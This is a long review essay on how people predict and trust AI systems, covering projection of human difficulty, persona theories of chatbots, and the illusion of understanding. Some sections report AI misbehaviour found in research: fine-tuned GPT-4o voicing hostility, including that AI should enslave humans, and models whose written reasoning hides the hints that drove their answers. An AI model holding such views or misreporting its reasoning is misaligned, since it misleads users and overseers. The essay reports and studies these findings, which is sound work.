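In real life people see a machine do many tasks, so they should be able to notice that what humans find hard is a poor guide to what the machine finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux show why they may not. Suppose a firm assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as people do, and starts by giving it only the hard tasks. If the AI does better than the staff, the firm concludes that it is more able and gives it the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that fully holds this assumption never settles on using AI for only one kind of task, even when that would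 be best. A firm that never tries AI can also keep a low opinion of it indefinitely, because it never sees evidence.

In one experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI should solve a problem, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI. An average of 14.4 of the 20 would then be solved, compared with 13.2 if the AI got them all and 10.1 if people did.

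Some participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with a plain "black box", which the instructions described without referring to a person. Of the 59 participants who worked with Morgan, 34% gave everything to the AI at the end, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. Fewer participants chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

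These groups are small, and they come from a second attempt at the experiment. In the first, with 309 people, the plain presentation also made participants less likely to give everything to the AI, but not more likely to choose the best plan. Many of them seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so the second time the researchers stated the school level. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which explains part of the difference. Participants' final estimates are better evidence about projection. Those who expected Morgan to do well on easy problems also expected it to do well on hard ones, but for the black box the two estimates were unrelated.

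### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

People may also assume that a machine confuses the same things as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents. Dewey matches each question to a human-checked answer, so its advice is sound but sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that chatbots rely on a question's wording, which is only a rough guide to its meaning. Two questions that mean the same to a parent can therefore get different answers.

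For example, parents asked Dewey, in various wordings, which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explained where in the car to put the seat, and another discussed brands of baby food. Neither was useful. A person might conceivably misunderstand the question and give the first answer, but would hardly respond with brands of baby food.

The experiment had 905 participants, all of them parents of children under 18, expecting a child or hoping to have one. Everyone read three good answers from a chatbot called Dewey, then two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for about half the participants and bizarre mistakes for the rest. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Trust in Dewey fell 75% more after the bizarre mistakes, and estimates of how often it was right fell 80% more.

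When participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen bizarre ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in link choices.

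The experiment shows that people care which kind of mistake a chatbot makes, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to care. Parents found most of Dewey's answers very useful, so its bizarre mistakes didn't mean it was bad overall. But the researchers did not compare it with other chatbots, and chatbots that make bizarre mistakes might be bad more often than those that make understandable ones.

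Dreyfuss and Raux don't take a position on whether projection is a bias. Users who know nothing about how a system was trained may learn faster by comparing it with people than by judging each task separately. How well this works depends on the machine. Zhou and colleagues found that language models generally did worse on questions people find harder, which suggests that projection is often a reasonable first guess.

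### Do silly mistakes cost a machine more?

If people project human ideas of difficulty onto a machine, they should be less willing to use a tool that fails on easy tasks than one that fails equally often on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and found little sign of such a difference. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success.

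Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But they bid only one or two cents less when the errors were on easy diagrams, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are also consistent with a true difference of about three cents, as much as the average bid fell with two additional errors.

These results conflict with projection less than they seem to. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed the easy ones had succeeded on the hard ones, which counts in its favour. In the invented example, an observer who sees one failure forecasts 13% if the item was easy and 25% if it was hard. If she instead sees one item of each kind, she forecasts 26% when the stranger failed the easy item and passed the hard one, and 31% when he did the reverse. In the simplest model that exam boards use, which the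 mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, only the number of correct answers matters, so the difference disappears. A person could therefore project fully and still bid the same for both tools.

Anthis and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that the pattern of errors was easy to see. People readily use calculators, which are nothing like people, because they know what calculators can do. Likewise, participants may not have minded a tool that failed on easy diagrams once they knew it did. In a questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI performance more than errors on hard ones did. Participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but the researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards.

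Some older results support projection more clearly. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid less if it missed targets that were easy to see, and they then disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they most needed help. This may be because people notice when the aid misses a target they can see, but may never learn that it missed one they also overlooked. That difference did not arise in the diagram experiment, because everyone saw every error.

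### The flawless machine

People who don't project may assume that a machine makes no errors at all. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues called this belief the perfect automation schema. In three experiments, nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, helped by either a machine or another person. They said they expected more from the machine, but they were more likely to ignore its help when they should have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this by assuming that a machine's errors stand out because people don't expect them. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues later divided the schema into high expectations of machines and the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is broken.

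A manager who abandons a model after one silly mistake may be judging it as he would a person, and think that anyone who fails at something so easy must be incompetent. Or he may expect machines to be perfect, and think that one that fails at anything must be broken. When the model fails at something hard, a manager who judges it like a person will forgive the error, while one who expects perfection will be just as disappointed as before.

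Both beliefs appear in the predictions about ChatGPT and school mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux report that 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person. But only 3% of participants gave ChatGPT 100% on every problem. Most people who expected perfection seem to have expected it only up to a certain level of difficulty.

High expectations of AI can improve people's own performance. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Kloft and colleagues in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them. The effect persisted when the researchers described the AI negatively.

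*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used trivia questions to compare how well people expect other people and AI systems to perform. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose language models that did about as well as the people in each topic. Participants who never saw the true scores expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points per set and the AI to beat them by 3.0.

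They also expected the AI's abilities to be correlated. Someone who thought the AI was good at art history usually thought it was good at video games too, even after seeing scores that showed otherwise. People made the same assumption about each other, but much less strongly. This fits the part of the ability model in which one level of ability covers everything. It isn't projection, because participants knew that people have strengths and weaknesses but allowed less for them in the AI.

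Another result of the study is harder to reconcile with projection. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they also expected another person to do badly, but they lowered their expectations of the AI much less. This may be because the questions were mostly factual. Someone who has never studied art history can easily imagine that a computer has all the dates stored, whereas a long calculation looks like hard work for anyone.

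### Games against language models

In a strategic game, a player who thinks a machine is flawless will expect it to reason perfectly. Even before language models, people played differently against computers. Christoph March reviewed more than 90 experiments in 2021 and found that people tend to be more selfish and more rational against computers than against other people.

In 2025 Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had the same participants play a guessing game for money against other people and against language models. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects the others to do this picks 22, and so on down to zero, which perfectly rational players pick if they expect everyone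 else to be perfectly rational.

Participants picked lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them picked zero. Most of the change came from participants who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who picked zero explained their choice by citing the models' ability to reason and, to the researchers' surprise, their willingness to cooperate. Presumably these participants hoped everyone would tie at zero.

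Participants in He and colleagues' study, by contrast, expected GPT-4o to guess no lower than people in a game of this kind. The two studies are compatible if most people don't see that the reasoning leads to zero, since they then can't expect a machine to choose zero by that reasoning. Both expectations would have been wrong for GPT-4o, whose average guess was 24. The best reply to that is about 16, so a participant who picked zero because they trusted the machine's logic would have lost to one who trusted it less and guessed closer to 16. Expecting GPT-4o to cooperate may be just as risky, because it rarely did so in the prisoner's dilemma.

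### What experience corrects

The assumption people make seems to depend on the task and on how the machine is presented. Projection is clearest for mathematics, where people can feel the difficulty themselves, and the experiment with Morgan suggests that a humanlike presentation strengthens it. People are most likely to expect perfection before they see the machine make an error, and when a task seems to require only looking things up or calculating. These conclusions are tentative because they come from comparing studies with different machines and participants.

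With experience, people correct their general opinion of a machine faster than their idea of what it is good at. Two thirds of the participants in the trivia study saw the true scores after every set. Kelly and colleagues found that these participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but by the end they still rated a good AI about 0.6 points out of 12 above an equally good person.

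Their estimates for separate topics remained less accurate. After the first round, participants who had a weak AI lowered their estimates by a similar amount for all four topics, even though they had underestimated it at mathematics and video games. They had not fully corrected this after 192 questions, with feedback after every dozen. Few people get such regular feedback in ordinary use.

People can learn a pattern faster if it is easy to see. The participants in the diagram experiment saw only ten examples, but these were in order of difficulty, with all the errors at one end. Afterwards, they bid nearly as much for a tool that failed on simple diagrams as for one that failed on complex ones. But people who stop using a machine get no more feedback. A parent who gives up on Dewey after the answer about baby food won't see the good answers that might have changed her mind.

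## Does a human-like character make a language model predictable?

Dewey only chose among stored answers, but developers train today's chatbots to behave like a particular kind of person, usually a helpful, polite and honest one. A manager who wants to know how such a chatbot will treat an angry customer could ask himself what a patient and honest employee would do. He would be using the same theory of mind that misleads people about other machines, but the developers have tried to make this one fit it.

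### How training produces a character

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches the network something about people. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to account for what Linda believes and what David wants. The model the researchers tried had David give her a lukewarm reference.

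After pre-training, a model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. To turn it into an assistant, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and have the model write the assistant's lines. Then, in post-training, they adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already produce. They call this character the Assistant, and distinguish it from the underlying model much as one distinguishes Hamlet from Shakespeare.

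Some developers publish a description of the character they want. OpenAI's Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024, explains, among other things, whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its model Claude to have. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training. Before Anthropic had published any such document, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. Anthropic confirmed that this description had played a part in training, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026).

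The manager can learn from such a document how the developer wants the chatbot to treat an angry customer, but the document is weaker evidence of how the chatbot will treat one. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) notes that little research has been published so far on how developers train character, so outsiders can't judge from the method how closely a model will match its description. Anthropic's constitution also applies only to the company's main public models.

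### The case for asking what such a person would do

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. People can then use ordinary ideas such as belief and desire to predict its behaviour, without supposing that the model has either. One of the paper's examples shows that they can even predict a mistake. France won the football World Cup in 2018, and Argentina won the next one in 2022. If a chatbot's training ended before the 2022 final and it can't look anything up, it is likely to name France as the current champions. A knowledgeable person would have said the same before the final, so anyone who knows the role and when the training ended can predict the error.

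Shanahan and colleagues also show where the comparison with a person fails. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it in twenty questions. A person would choose an object at the start and stick to it, but a chatbot may choose nothing and just produce answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object. A user who imagined a person keeping a secret would have been wrong to think there was a chosen object to discover. Shanahan and colleagues add that recording the object in a hidden note would fix this, and many current models do write out reasoning before they reply. Their paper also deals mainly with models before post-training.

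Marks and colleagues go further and claim that reasoning about the Assistant as if it were human helps predict what it will do in new situations. Part of their evidence is behaviour that nobody seems to have trained. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 complete a thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

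These examples suggest that models draw on characters from their training text, but they also show how hard it is to know which one. Someone who pictured a conscientious shopkeeper would not have predicted the blazer, because a real shopkeeper who promised to deliver in person could have done so.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Researchers can identify a pattern of activity that occurs when a network processes, for example, people's sarcastic remarks. When they artificially strengthen that pattern, the Assistant becomes sarcastic too. Marks and colleagues also cite Christina Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern that separates the Assistant from other characters. This pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

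None of this measures how well anyone predicts a chatbot. Marks and his co-authors say they have found the approach useful over several years, but they work at Anthropic and know Claude far better than most users do.

### Are people with better theory of mind better at using AI?

If a chatbot responds much as a person would, people who are good at understanding others should get more out of it. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025) reports that they do. Its 667 participants answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, on their own, people got about 56% of the questions right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and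 Llama by 23.

The researchers estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. The two abilities were distinct. Participants with a better theory of mind did better with AI, but not alone. Riedl told Northeastern University that the difference shows in what people write. Some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without including the question. Others explained that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old.

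Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a good theory of mind, so something else, such as clear writing or practice with chatbots, may explain the correlation. General intelligence is a less likely explanation, because it should also have helped people working alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's answers varied as users' perspective-taking rose and fell from moment to moment. A fixed trait can't explain that, though changes in the difficulty of the questions might affect both perspective-taking and answer quality.

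These momentary changes suggest that the researchers judged perspective-taking at least partly from the messages themselves. If so, part of the finding may be that more considerate messages get better answers, which is useful but less surprising. The study also measured how well people worked with a chatbot, not how well they predicted it. A participant who leaves out the question has forgotten that the chatbot can't see it, and would have the same trouble when asking a librarian for help. Remembering to include the question doesn't require any idea of which answers the chatbot will get wrong.

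Participants did more than copy the AI, however. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reanalyses the study, reports that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. It also reports that people with no theory of mind would gain nothing from the AI, but this estimate is very uncertain (−0.07, with a plausible range from −0.84 to 0.70). The top of that range is close to the average improvement on the questions the AI couldn't solve, which was 0.80, apparently on the same scale, so such people might still benefit considerably.

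Gains this large may not be typical. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

### Small changes in wording

The manager's method works only if the chatbot reacts to the same features of a situation as a person would. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tested this with 30 short moral scenarios. It changed the meaning of each by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both. The table shows the average ratings before and after some of the changes.

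| Original scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closed the lift before an elderly neighbour could get in | an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

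Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but only at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. Even CENTAUR, a model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25 points.

A manager who predicted the models' ratings of the original scenarios from his own reactions would have done very well. He would probably have concluded that the models had a normal sense of right and wrong, and would then have been off by about four points on the beard case. His early success would have made him more confident but no better at predicting the cases that mattered.

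One weakness of the test is that people disagreed a good deal about many of the reworded scenarios, which makes their average a less clear standard. Another is that the models are old or small by current standards, and newer ones may well account for the mosquito. The researchers think the problem is more fundamental, because models learn from text and should therefore generalise to text that looks similar, whether or not it means the same. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* suggests that models sometimes react to wording as people do.

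Marks and colleagues discuss a similar failure, in which models give strange answers to altered versions of famous riddles. In one riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and the surgeon can't operate on the boy because "he is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models have given the same answer to a version that says the surgeon is the boy's father.

They do not think such mistakes count against their theory. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps the author wanted him to be wrong or didn't know any better. In the same way, a model may be trying to write the lines of a competent Assistant but lack the ability. They therefore expect a chatbot to have human-like intentions, but not always to carry them out as a human would. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a manager who needs to know whether the chatbot's answer will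 be right. It also makes the theory harder to test, unless someone decides beforehand which failures will count as poor execution.

### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 answers to programming requests. Each answer contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. When the researchers then asked the model a selection of open questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful. It wrote, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

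Experts did not expect these results. When the study came out, Owain Evans, who leads the group, wrote that the team had first given AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, even though they only had to recognise them as likely rather than think of them themselves.

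Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of person would write such code. Suppose that before the extra training there is a 90% chance that the Assistant is an honest and competent programmer, a 9% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that a competent programmer leaves a hole in 1% of programs, a careless one in 30% and a malicious one in 80%. By Bayes' rule, after one program with a hole, the probability of carelessness is about 61% and that of malice is 18%. After three in a row, the probability of malice rises to 68%, and hardly anyone would leave a hole in all of 6,000 programs by accident.

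This explanation also fits another of Betley's results. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model didn't become hostile. Someone who gives a teacher the insecure code they asked for is being helpful.

Evidence from inside the model also supports this explanation. Researchers who studied GPT-4o after similar training found a pattern of activity that occurs when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the hostile answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. The idea of a bad character therefore seems to describe something in the network, and not just to explain its answers after the fact.

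It is less clear that anyone could have used the idea to predict the result. The probabilities above were invented to fit it. Someone who thought mainly of careless programmers would have predicted sloppy answers, and someone who expected the training to affect only code would have predicted nothing unusual. The calculation also overstates the effect. Taken literally, it implies that almost nothing of the honest character should remain after 6,000 examples, but the model gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that extra training works just like Bayes' rule.

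The persona account has had more success with later experiments. If training on bad code is harmful only because of what the code implies about its author, rewriting the training requests to ask for bad code should prevent the damage. Two groups showed in 2025 that this works, though Betley's result with the computer security class had already suggested it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. That result is hard to foresee without thinking about who would use such names. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

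These forecasts give the direction of a change but not its size. A developer still has to train the model and count its hostile answers to find out whether they make up one in five or one in five thousand.

### Asking the model for its reasons

When a colleague does something odd, a manager can ask her why. Chatbots also answer such questions readily, and many models now write out their reasoning before they reply. But several studies suggest that these accounts are a poor guide to why the model did what it did.

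In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A person would have given the same explanation, and it would probably have been accurate.

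That same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether it appeared in the model's written reasoning. It did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, a manager reading the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had led to it.

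In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave plausible reasons each time. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself like this on 13% of the pairs, but the best models did so on well under 1%. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 being asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, replied that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct.

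People also misreport their own reasons, but listeners can sometimes catch this by imagining themselves in the speaker's place and asking whether those reasons would have moved them. This check is much less useful with a language model, because its training favours explanations that people find convincing. For example, a model's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the 1 sounds right because people add that way.

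Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the written steps must then contain much of the reasoning, which makes it hard for the model to leave out important parts. A model can add two small numbers or pick up a hint without writing out steps.

### Values, manner and competence

Marks and his co-authors think the intentional stance is useful for predicting a chatbot, but they are unsure how much of its behaviour the character explains. The researchers who reworded the moral scenarios consider the stance misleading and recommend comparing a model with people again for every new use. The stance may also work for a chatbot's manner and values but not for its competence.

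Much of the evidence fits this third view. Developers train a chatbot's manner and values to match a description that people can understand, but they don't train it to find hard what people find hard. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* mentions the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, which became famous because language models got it wrong. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. A user couldn't predict this mistake from a description of the assistant as thoughtful and honest.

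But a chatbot's values can also surprise people. In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was more generous to a stranger than participants expected, but much less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. It isn't obvious what kind of person would do both. Participants might have predicted better by imagining someone who had read a lot about both fairness and game theory, but they would have needed to know which subject each question would bring to mind.

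An experiment could separate these views by having people predict a model's replies to new requests. One group would read a description of the model's character, another would study a sample of its past replies, and a control group would get neither. All three would predict whether the model refuses, what tone it takes and whether its answer is correct. If the stance works only for manner and values, the description should improve predictions of refusals and tone but barely improve predictions of correctness. If the description stops helping people predict even refusals when the requests contain changes like "shave" for "shame", the stance is misleading. The sample replies would test an older idea from *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), that people need to learn a separate theory of an AI system's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

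Another kind of test would examine how a model produces a particular reply. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play someone who knows about the Games and lies, or it might switch, whenever the Games come up, to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both would give the same reply about the Olympics. But if the user then asked about a 2022 election in the same conversation, probably only the liar would know the result.

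Some behaviour may not come from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between asking a question about dice (heads) and asking for help with poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances over many versions of the experiment. The model was writing the user's words, so considering what an honest Assistant would say gave no reason to expect a biased coin. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the text outside its own turns, or the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own. In the second case, someone who knew the Assistant's character perfectly could still mispredict the model.

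## Why do human decisions feel easier to understand, and what does that do to trust?

People's sense that they understand someone's decisions may affect whom or what they trust, even when they can't explain or predict those decisions. Psychologists test this sense by asking people to explain what they think they understand.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings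 were lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely reason is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" She wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get.

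### A judge and an algorithm

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) applied the method to decision-makers. About 400 online participants read that either a judge or an algorithm estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend if released on parole. Half rated their understanding of the process straight away, from 1 to 7. The others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. Two more experiments of the same size covered video job interviews and scans for osteoarthritis, a joint disease.

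| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm assessing scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings by 2.1 points for the judge but only 0.9 for the algorithm. Afterwards, participants felt they understood the judge and the algorithm almost equally badly. The recruiter's rating stayed 0.8 points above the algorithm's, perhaps because many participants had been to job interviews and actually knew something about how recruiters judge people.

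Nobody checked whether the explanations were correct. A lower rating may mean that people discovered how little they knew, but someone who can't explain how a judge assesses prisoners might still predict her decisions better than an algorithm's. The small chemistry test by Vafa and colleagues, in which people were better at judging other people's answers than models' answers, suggests this is possible. The experiments therefore show that people's advantage in explaining human decisions is smaller than it feels, but they don't show the same for predicting those decisions.

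### How much of the illusion comes from projection?

Bonezzi and colleagues thought that people project their own way of making a decision onto a judge more than onto an algorithm. They tested this by changing how well people thought they understood their own decisions. Half of 400 new participants read that the risk of reoffending is easy to assess and that ordinary people are good at it. The rest read that it is very difficult to assess and that ordinary people are bad at it. Everyone rated how well they understood how they would assess the risk themselves, then how a judge or an algorithm does it. They then tried to explain the judge's or algorithm's process and rated their understanding of it again.

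When participants had read that the task was easy, their ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. When they had read that it was hard, their ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be chance. Reading that the task was easy or hard thus changed the illusion of understanding for the judge but had no clear effect on it for the algorithm. Participants' understanding of their own decisions correlated at 0.76 with their initial understanding of the judge's decisions and at 0.48 with their initial understanding of the algorithm's.

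The correlation for the algorithm is still fairly high, which may be because some people give high ratings to everything or because people project onto algorithms too, only less. The texts also allow an explanation other than projection, since judges are people and someone who reads that ordinary people are good at assessing risk learns something about judges.

A third experiment avoids that problem. Before rating their understanding of a radiologist or an algorithm, some participants had to say how they differed from it. This reduced the later fall in ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36 points, but had no reliable effect for the algorithm. The participants had learned nothing new about radiology, so projection is the most natural explanation. Some of the fall remained, however, and Bonezzi and colleagues accept that the illusion has other causes. One may be that people think about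 humans more abstractly than about algorithms.

In an additional experiment about recruiters, this illusory understanding also led people to trust human decisions more. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that it could also make people trust them less. The effect depends on what people find when they examine their own thinking. Someone who knows that he tends to favour applicants like himself may assume that a recruiter does the same, and prefer the algorithm.

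### Explaining medical AI

Patients also seem to overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions, and this affects which services they are willing to use. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, report five experiments with 2,699 participants. In one, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm checks images of skin for cancer, then explained the process and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. In later experiments, people who felt they understood algorithms less well than doctors were also less willing to use algorithms.

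A simple diagram was enough to change this. It showed a program comparing a photograph of a mole with collections of harmless and cancerous moles, and reporting a high risk if the mole looked more like the cancerous ones. Participants who saw a diagram became more willing to use the algorithm, and no less willing to use a doctor. The gap in willingness favoring the doctor fell from 0.57 points to almost nothing in one experiment, and from 1.08 to 0.58 in another.

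Cadario and colleagues also ran two Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app, which Google showed about 14,000 times in total. One said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the first advertisement 3.3% of the times it appeared, and on the second 6.4%. Clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller step than relying on a diagnosis, and the longer text may have attracted people for other reasons, but the result suggests that the effect also occurs outside questionnaires.

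The diagram is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone predict which moles the algorithm will misclassify. It would describe an app that misses half of all cancers as well as one that misses hardly any, and it would presumably make people more willing to use either. Explanations like this may correct an unfair comparison with doctors, whom patients don't understand either, but they give no reason to think the app works.

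### When do people prefer the machine?

If a sense of understanding were essential to trust, people would usually avoid algorithms. The most famous evidence that they do comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (their own or another participant's). Those who had seen the model make errors chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more tolerant of human errors.

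Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), point out that other researchers often cite this work as showing a general dislike of algorithms. In its control groups, where participants hadn't seen the model perform, most people chose the model. Seeing the model fail made participants less likely to choose it.

Logg and her co-authors then measured how far people follow identical advice with different labels. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could revise the estimate. The researchers calculated

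weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, reads the advice that he weighs 163, and changes her guess to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her "weight on advice" is 45%. That was the average for participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so following the advice would have helped both groups.

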